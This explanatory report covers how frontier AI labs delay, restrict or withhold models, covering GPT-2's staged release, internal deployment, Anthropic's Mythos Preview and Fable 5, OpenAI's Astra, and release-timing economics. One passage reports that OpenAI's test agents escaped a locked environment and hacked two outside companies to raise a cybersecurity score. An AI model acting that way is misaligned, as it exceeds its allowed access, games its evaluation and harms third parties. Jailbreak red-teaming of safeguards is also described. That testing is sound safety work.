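# Why frontier AI labs hold back models, and what they tell governments about models they have not released

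## What does it mean for a lab to hold back a model?

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Laws usually define these "frontier models" by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. A lab can finish a model and use it internally, then release it to the public months later, release only a reduced version, or never release it. People call all of these "holding back" the model, but they differ in who can use it, for how long, and what outsiders learn about it.

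### From training to public release

To build a language model, a lab first trains a neural network on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. This produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Post-training then turns this raw model into an assistant that follows instructions. Along the way engineers save copies, or "snapshots", and they may keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for tests, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains. So when outsiders later refer to "the model", they are referring to a family of related files, and staff may first use an earlier snapshot than the one customers get.

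Labs test a model for safety during training and afterwards. Staff test whether the model can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether it behaves as its makers intend. Some labs also invite outside testers, including government bodies. Most of this testing is preparation for release. Checking models before internal use is a newer practice. Anthropic held its first 24-hour review of this kind before it opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026.

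Internal deployment is the use of a finished or nearly finished model for real work inside the lab that made it, such as writing code, running experiments or generating training data for the next model. It lasts weeks or months before a possible public release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reserve the term for systems that only the developing organisation can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include any model that a lab uses for "privileged" tasks like AI research and the upkeep of its core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The broader definition fits practice better because labs keep using models internally after release. It also distinguishes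 internal deployment from non-release. An unreleased model affects nobody while it sits idle on a server, unless someone steals it, but it influences what the lab builds next once it is writing the lab's code. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, make this point by placing internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment.

After that, a lab may run a limited preview, which gives access to a chosen group of outside organisations, called trusted partners. Public release follows when anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, or when the lab publishes the weights.

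| Stage | Who can use the model | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The team that trains it | Usually nothing, not even that the model exists |
| Safety testing | Testing staff and invited outside testers | Results, if the lab publishes them later |
| Internal deployment | The lab's employees, and software agents working for them | Whatever the lab announces or employees leak |
| Limited preview | Trusted partners, on the lab's terms | The lab's own description, and what partners may report |
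| Public release | Anyone who signs up or pays; with published weights, anyone with the hardware | How the released version behaves |

A lab's main public document about a model is its system card, a long description of the model and its tests. Labs have normally published the card when they released the model. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview was its first for a model it was not making generally available.

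### Five practices under one name

The simplest way to hold back a model is to delay its release to everyone outside the lab. OpenAI, for example, reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, a case cited in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

A lab can instead release the model to a few partners. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, to use for cybersecurity work.

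A lab can also give the public a weaker or more guarded version of a model while withholding the full one from them. A guarded version has the same weights, with filters added. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company released one set of weights under two names, Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Claude Fable 5 for general use. When the filters on Fable 5 detect a request about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A weaker version is a different model, which a lab can make by distillation, where one model is trained on the outputs of another. A researcher in the interview study expected labs to keep their large base models to themselves and sell cheaper models distilled from them, partly because rivals could distil a large model once it was on sale.

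Labs sometimes decide never to release a model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds AI models, made that decision in 2019 about some of its internal language models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment only. Of the 20 researchers in the interview study who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected labs to deploy them publicly.

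Labs also announce results from a model without giving access to it. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, noted that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and that the public would not get it for months. Outsiders learn from such an announcement that the model exists, and they can check its output, line by line if it is a proof. But they cannot try the model on problems they choose, so they learn little about how often it fails.

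One decision can combine several of these practices. For example, the June 2026 release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was both a partner release and a guarded release of the same model. Until a delay ends, people outside the lab can't tell it from a decision to keep the model for internal use only.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The vocabulary of holding back comes largely from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), trained to predict the next word on text from eight million web pages. It wrote coherent paragraphs, which was new. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not publish the trained model because people might use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and phishing. It published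 a much smaller version instead. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release" and defined it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". It published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI intended to use the nine months for study. Four research institutions received access to the larger models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, and OpenAI's staff watched online forums for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the process.

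The findings were mixed. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the gain came with the 774-million version, which was already public, and OpenAI took the small further gain as a reason to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but the company thought a working system would probably need 99.9% or more.

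OpenAI found "no strong evidence" of actual misuse. It saw people discussing spam and phishing, but saw no one writing the code. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The monitoring covered public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that state-backed groups and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe. There was also no comparison case, and nine months without strong evidence of misuse would be expected whether the staged release worked or GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

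By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student chose not to publish his copy, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, in part to show that it could be done. By November, larger language models than GPT-2 were publicly available, so the staged release was protecting very little. OpenAI said it was keeping to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

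### How company servers changed the term

OpenAI released GPT-2 by publishing its weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that someone who shares information cannot later revoke it, and that recipients can pass it on. Withholding one component does not help much. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could do nothing with the chatbot unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

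OpenAI took a different approach with its next model, GPT-3, in June 2020. It kept the weights on servers it controlled and gave customers access through an API (application programming interface), which let their software send text to the model and receive an answer. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, the models were too large and expensive for most people to run, and the company could respond to misuse. It started with a private beta for selected customers, reviewed each application before it went live, and said it would cut off harmful uses. Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access, in which people can use the tool but don't get the information needed to copy or alter it.

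Now that labs can offer models through an API, staged release has come to mean widening access in steps, with time between them to find and fix problems. A lab can't take back weights it has published, so a cautious lab that publishes weights starts with a small model and works up. With an API, the lab can offer its full model from the start, gradually allow more users or uses, and reverse a step that goes wrong. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) still lists staged release as one of six levels of access, between "fully closed" and access through a hosted interface, but in current usage the term describes a movement across several of those levels.

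The power to withdraw access has been useful. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. OpenAI also learned things from wider use that its own research had not shown. It wrote that misuse through the API often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, which is an argument for giving some outsiders early access.

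A lab that keeps a model on its servers still has imperfect control over it. Approved users can share passwords or screens, as Solaiman points out. Weights can also leak during a staged release, as those of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did 12 days after its makers first offered access to a hosted version. Cutting off a user does not retrieve the outputs they have already collected, which may be enough for distillation.

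### The internal-public gap

The internal-public gap is how far the best model used inside a lab is ahead of the best model the public can use. One can measure it in months or in capability, and the two measures can differ. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same age and score about the same in most areas, but in cybersecurity Fable 5 performs only about as well as the older Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 answers those questions for it. The gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is therefore considerable for a security researcher without partner status, even though it is zero in months.

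A given number of months also matters more when progress is fast. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026 about the access of outside safety researchers and auditors, guesses that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months. It then applies a three-month lag to a forecasting model of how much AI speeds up software research. When the newest model makes insiders 2.8 times as fast, outsiders using a model three months older are perhaps twice as fast, so insiders are ahead by a factor of 1.4. Later in the projection, the same lag gives speedups of 84 and 9, which puts insiders ahead by a factor of about nine. These numbers assume a particular curve of accelerating progress and, according to the post, probably overstate the gap for work outside software. But on any curve where growth speeds up, a constant delay produces a widening gap in capability.

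The post also lists causes of unequal access unrelated to release dates. Safeguards may block requests that insiders can make, high prices and rate limits may keep outsiders from running a model at the scale insiders do, and employees may be able to train the model further for their own tasks. A lab can therefore keep part of its lead even after it releases its best model.

Outsiders can rarely measure the gap between a lab's internal and public models, because that requires knowing what the best internal model is. Mills's sources called the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI "far more powerful" than the public ones, but that description doesn't specify how large the gap is.

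### Who gets told

Disclosure has at least four audiences that want different information: the public, rival labs, investors and governments. A regulator may need to know how often a human reviews the code that a model writes for the lab's training systems. A rival would like to know when the lab's next model is coming and how the lab divides its computing power, and could use either to plan its own releases.

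Publication reaches all four audiences at once, so a lab cannot inform the public without informing its rivals. Private disclosure can be more selective. A lab can brief an agency in confidence, as some laws now require for risks from internal use, or show a model privately to investors. It can also give an outside evaluator access to internal information. Anthropic shared internal documents with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and answered questions about its own assessment of sabotage risk.

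Charnock and colleagues base their proposals on this difference. Labs would give the public high-level summaries and send sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. A lab might tell an auditor immediately which model family an internal model belongs to, and tell everyone else after a short delay. One of their reasons for limiting public disclosure concerns safety as much as trade secrets. If a lab announced that it was moving much of its computing power to internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own internal research.

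Because of this separation, the public cannot tell a lab that has briefed a government thoroughly from one that has said nothing. The separation can also fail. Researchers in the interview study named insider leaks and a culture of boasting about capabilities among the pressures that make internal progress public.

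## What does a lab gain and lose by waiting?

A finished model brings in no sales until the lab releases it, so a lab that waits must expect to gain something else. Labs mostly cite safety when they explain a delay. Critics suspect commercial motives too, and a delay can serve both purposes.

### Reasons to wait

The reason labs give most openly for waiting is that their safeguards against misuse are not ready. A more capable model may help with attacks that existing filters miss, and the lab wants to find those gaps before outsiders do. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analyses how the model could help cyberattackers. The company told investors that the results may lead it to delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). OpenAI also had cyber concerns when it paused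 parts of its work on a model called Astra in 2026.

Labs worry about thieves as well as users, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the lab's filters. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted the time to tighten security around the weights and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model follows its users' intentions and respects human values. Although the headline mentions release, Anthropic delayed training, which is a bigger sacrifice than delaying the release of a finished model because the lab has no new model to use internally in the meantime.

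A more commercial reason to hold back a model is limited computing power. Chips used to serve customers can't also be training or testing the next model. In 2026 rapid growth in customer demand strained Anthropic's supply, and the company rented a large data centre tied to Elon Musk's operations, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. Scarcity alone is a weak reason to withhold a model, because the lab can raise the price or ration use until demand fits the supply. It becomes a strong reason if the lab would earn more by using the chips itself.

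Stix and colleagues argue that labs might soon gain more from using a model for their own research than from selling it. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers a lab has. If a model could do their job, a lab could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude already wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But a lab can sell a model and use it for research at the same time, so internal use is a reason to hold the model back only if the lab is short of computing power, or if rivals who bought access would get the same boost. Stix and colleagues expect the concern about rivals to matter most in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. One company, Safe Superintelligence, has announced that superintelligence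 will be its first and only product. The idea that larger labs would hold models back for internal use is an inference by outsiders.

Rivals can also copy a released model by distillation. Amodei has called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", in a statement quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog. A limited preview makes copying harder because the lab has fewer accounts to watch. Anthropic still sells access to very capable models, so it evidently expects to lose less from copying than from not selling.

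Finally, an incident could bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Anthropic told investors that any safety-related incident, "whether actual or perceived", could significantly damage its business (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). Delaying a release can prevent some incidents, but not those that happen during a lab's own testing. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

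### Reasons to release

The obvious reason to release a model is revenue. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and had committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A lab keeps selling its older models while it waits, so a delay costs it only the additional sales the new model would have brought. Those sales can be substantial when a rival has a better model. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz links the slowdown to customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's recent models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentions claims that demand dips at that time of year.

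Investors want growth, and some have told Anthropic so. The Information reported that some of them wanted Amodei to talk less about AI doom. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, another investor said the company's warnings were credible. In September 2026, with its share offering approaching, Anthropic said that its safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to limit the release of Astra. The timing fits the theory that the offering made Anthropic more lenient, but more accurate filters would also interrupt people less, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

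A release should also help with recruitment, since researchers can point to a public model as their work, but not to a secret one. Most of the evidence from 2026, though, concerns the appeal of caution, and a lab that attracts researchers by being careful can lose them if it rushes. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic that year because of its reputation for safety, according to the website The State of AI. He later resigned over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Several prominent safety researchers have also broken with the company.

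Wide use also reveals faults that staff miss. Stix and colleagues point out that labs partly discover what a model can do by using it and watching early users, because the science of testing is immature. Employees are unusual users, many of them programmers who know how the model works, and they are unlikely to notice, for example, how often a biology filter blocks a nurse's harmless question. A limited preview brings in some outsiders, but if the partners are all security teams, they will mostly find faults that affect security work.

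### The charge of marketing

Some critics think "too dangerous to release" is a sales pitch. After the US government asked for limits on new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* called the episode "great marketing for these vendors", because a product the government wants to keep from the public must be valuable. Lansing's charge is milder. He thinks talking loudly about risk is good public relations for Anthropic because it makes the company look trustworthy.

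The State of AI agrees that for years such warnings did Anthropic little harm and set it apart from competitors, but argues that they mean more in a share prospectus, where a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. The point is fair but limited, because shareholders rarely sue a company for warning them too much.

Even if the critics are right about the publicity, the models may still be dangerous. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone undetected for nearly two decades, and the software's maintainers can check such findings whatever Anthropic's motives were. What a lab gives up is a better guide to its motives. It may give up very little by announcing a powerful model and selling it to a few partners. But Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving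 more than 100 other employees from the teams that build its models, which is a lot to give up for publicity.

### What a month's delay is worth

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a month's delay would cost a lab $300 million in profit, free computing power worth $100 million for other work, and cut the chance of a serious incident from 3% to 1%. If an incident would cost the lab $5 billion, the lower risk is worth 2% of that, or $100 million. Waiting would then gain the lab $200 million and cost it $300 million, so the lab would release the model now.

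Suppose the same incident would cost society $50 billion, including the lab's $5 billion. The lower risk is then worth 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion, to society. After adding the value of the freed computing and subtracting the lost profit, the net gain is $800 million. Society is better off waiting unless customers lose more than that by getting the model a month late.

In general, a lab that cares only about its own profit waits if

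Δp × L + C > π

where Δp is the fall in the probability of an incident, L is what the incident would cost the lab, C is the value of the freed computing and π is the lost profit. With the figures above, the lab would wait only if L were more than $10 billion, which means that it would have to bear over a fifth of the total harm instead of a tenth. More effective safety work would not change its decision. Even if the month removed the whole 3% risk, the lab would gain only $150 million from the lower risk and $100 million from the computing, which is still less than $300 million.

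A lab may be unable to pay its share of the losses from the worst incidents. Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The victims would then bear whatever the lab and its insurers could not pay, and a lab thinking only of its own losses would not count that harm when deciding whether to wait.

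The probabilities are the weakest part of any real calculation of this kind. Nobody has a long record of incidents to estimate them from, and a lab that wants to release can easily persuade itself that another month of waiting would make little difference.

### When a rival can release first

Competition makes waiting harder. Suppose two identical labs, A and B, have each finished a model like the one above. A lab that waits while the other releases loses $300 million, of which $100 million comes from delayed sales and $200 million from customers who go to the rival. The table gives each lab's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with both releasing now.

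| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A +100, B +100 | A −100, B +200 |
| A releases | A +200, B −100 | A 0, B 0 |

If both wait, no customers switch, so each lab loses $100 million and gains $200 million. If only A waits, A loses the full $300 million and ends up $100 million worse off, while B gains the customers who switch. Whatever B does, A earns $100 million more by releasing, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both release even though each would be $100 million better off if both waited.

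In Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, the choice is of a date instead of a simple yes or no. Each lab's model improves with time, but more and more slowly, and the first to release takes a share α of the market that is larger than half. A lab that releases at time t earns

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

where r is the rate at which future profits lose value, v(q(t)) is what customers will pay for a model of that quality, and s is the lab's market share. A lab without rivals waits until further work adds value no faster than delay destroys it. A lab with a rival has to release earlier, up to the point where being first with a worse model pays as well as being second with a better one.

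Competition can shorten the wait considerably. In the simplest version of Qi's model, quality equals 1 − e^(−t) after t years, and profits lose about 10% of their value each year. A lab without rivals would wait about 29 months. If there are two competing labs and the first to release gets 60% of the market, both release in under nine months. If the first gets 55%, they release after about a year. Qi also finds that additional competitors make the race worse.

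It is less certain how much harm the haste does. Qi assumes that better models are always safer, so more development time reduces harm. Extra months of work on a frontier model can also make it better at hacking. The finding that rivals hurry each other does not depend on that assumption, but waiting would make society safer only if labs spent the time making their models safe.

Labs can also lose their reason to release first if they expect to face the same choice again. Suppose each lab waits until the other releases early, and never waits again after that. Releasing early then earns a lab an extra $100 million once, but costs it $100 million in every later round. Waiting is worthwhile if each lab thinks, after each round, that another is at least as likely as not. Labs release new models often, so there should be many rounds. But a lab that expects the next model to decide the race doesn't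 expect later rounds to matter, so it still has a reason to release first.

Labs must also be able to see whether their rivals are holding back. Qi finds that voluntary commitments can keep labs waiting if the commitments are public and rivals can detect a breach. A release is public, but outsiders can't see how heavily a lab is using an unreleased model for research. Two labs could therefore keep a promise about release dates while racing each other internally.

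A large lead has a similar effect, because customers won't leave for a much worse product. If waiting cost a lab less than $100 million instead of $200 million in lost customers, it would do better to wait whatever its rival did.

### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay new models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment and introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", a set of goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against, as techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. The blog notes that investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it made the commitment. By mid-2026 the figure was about $965 billion, so the company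 had far more to lose from a pause.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave a different explanation, saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs continued to advance. This goes further than the payoff table, in which a lab that waits alone loses money but still makes its own model safer. Kaplan's argument works only if a rival's model would cause much the same harm anyway. That is plausible for a capability such as finding software flaws, if a competitor is about to sell it without safeguards, but less plausible for accidents caused by Anthropic's own systems, which happen less often if Anthropic is more careful, whatever other labs do.

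The current policy has a special procedure for arguments like Kaplan's. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risk from other companies' AI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, must both approve it. Sharma calls these safeguards substantive but asks who would settle a disagreement between the chief executive, the board and the trust.

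The delay of November 2026 does not fit the simple game, because Anthropic slowed down without a promise from anyone else. This may be partly because better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable asset. Amodei also proposed that every lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, but for now Anthropic will try 14 days by itself. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint a lab will accept when its competitors have to follow the same rule. A lab that drops a binding promise can still choose to slow down, but its rivals can no longer count on it to do so.

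### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

In July 2026 employees of the leading labs described the same problem in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

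The signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". This is good evidence for the two-lab game because they know the pressure first-hand, but they also have a reason to blame it. A lab that says competition leaves it no choice has an excuse for whatever it releases. The petition was also easy to sign, because it asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary and committed nobody to doing so.

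In a September letter, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs themselves to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). If the labs could check on one another, the framework would create a repeated game in which each could see the others' restraint. It would also have to cover foreign labs. Many in the US industry and government fear that a slowdown by American companies alone would let China, whose open-weight models are closing the gap, take the lead.

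Some critics think the labs are still asking for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei, in the essay Lifland was responding to, called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Both are discussing the pace of development, which would not necessarily slow even if a lab postponed every public release.

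### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must first file a registration statement, the Form S-1, with a prospectus that lists the main risks to the business. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

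Anthropic listed delay as a business risk in the prospectus. It warned that its safety measures may slow its capability gains compared with competitors and affect revenue growth, as EconoTimes reported. As an example, it said it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights. Anthropic also warned that the regulation it advocates could "affect how and when we develop or release new models". Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will invite outside evaluators in even if other labs don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

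Ordinary shareholders have little power to force a release. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of others the company affects and its stated public purpose. Investors can still sell their shares or refuse to fund the next data centre. Sharma therefore suggests that the finance chief work out how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer contracts and pay before the board approves a launch. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the board has little practical power to stop a release, even if it has the formal authority.

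A prospectus is also written for people who might lose money on the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and he wants AI companies to publish a second document covering those. In the worked example, investors need to know about the $5 billion, and the public would want to know about the other $45 billion.

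Amodei announced the six-week delay 11 days after trading began, giving shareholders their first chance to react to one. The shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. Perhaps investors liked the caution, or took it as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. They may also have been reacting to rumours from the preceding weekend, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The rise doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence that a lab's share price doesn't automatically fall when the lab announces a delay.

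## Which models have labs held back, and how far ahead are they?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model because it was unusually good at hacking, and both published enough to reconstruct much of what happened. Neither was acting on a government order, which distinguishes these cases from the export controls that took Anthropic's next models offline for a time in June and from the limited launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

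### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The public first heard of the model when a draft blog post leaked through a misconfigured content management system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft warned of a coming wave of models that would find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic's official documents gave no hint of this, and its most recent risk report discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model.

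Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which lets organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers find them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: nine technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). Google, a direct competitor of Anthropic, could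 therefore use a model that the public could not, though only for security work.

Anthropic said it held back Mythos Preview because the model's skill at finding software flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. In a few weeks of testing, the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's developers don't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. Wide access would have helped attackers exploit such flaws before anyone could fix them.

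Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to hold back its most capable model. According to the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and had concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It held the model back because of the risk of ordinary cyberattacks, which none of those categories covers. The decision speaks well of Anthropic's judgement, but it also suggests that the policy is an incomplete guide to what the company will do.

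Mythos Preview was well ahead of Opus 4.6 across a broad range of tests, even though Opus 4.6 was only two months old, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted. Anthropic said the improvement was larger than its earlier trend would predict. It attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up AI research, but was less confident of this than it had been for any previous model.

Outsiders could check some of this. Anthropic described three finds in software whose maintainers had already issued repairs:

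- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem
- a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine

Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its full descriptions of many unrepaired flaws. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and nobody can work out the text from it. Once Anthropic publishes a description, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had the details in April. This proves that particular finds were real, but it does not confirm the total of "thousands" or show how many of the model's reports were false alarms. Invited testers, including government organisations, could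 try the model themselves. Partners later provided further evidence, finding more than 10,000 flaws by June that they rated high or critical in severity.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop". Seven days later the company released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and said the model's new safeguards were robust enough for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly Anthropic had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

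The two statements are hard to reconcile, but Anthropic's wording suggests that it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise on 2 June, then settled for strong ones on 9 June. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Most questions about biology and chemistry, even harmless ones, went to the older Opus 4.8. The safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though a biologist would have encountered them far more often.

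Some evidence suggested that the safeguards were strong. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way round the filters that works on almost any request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic conceded that blocking every universal jailbreak is probably impossible and aimed to make them slow and costly to find.

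Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, so Fable 5 was not Mythos Preview with filters added. Mythos 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview or slightly better, at less than half the price. The public therefore never got Mythos Preview, but it got an equivalent for most purposes nine weeks after the announcement, and 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff started using the original.

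Fable 5's lower running cost may have helped make its release possible, along with better filters. Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and charge for it by use, unless there was computing capacity to spare. The more expensive Mythos Preview would presumably have been harder to supply to the general public in April. Anthropic cited only security as its reason for waiting, and that concern was real, but it probably gave up less by waiting than a lab with idle chips would have.

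### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI went further in August and slowed the development of a model as well as its release. The model, Astra, belonged to the generation after GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable public model for hacking. On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework, which it calls the Preparedness Framework. It had rated earlier models no higher than "High" for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

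- find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal

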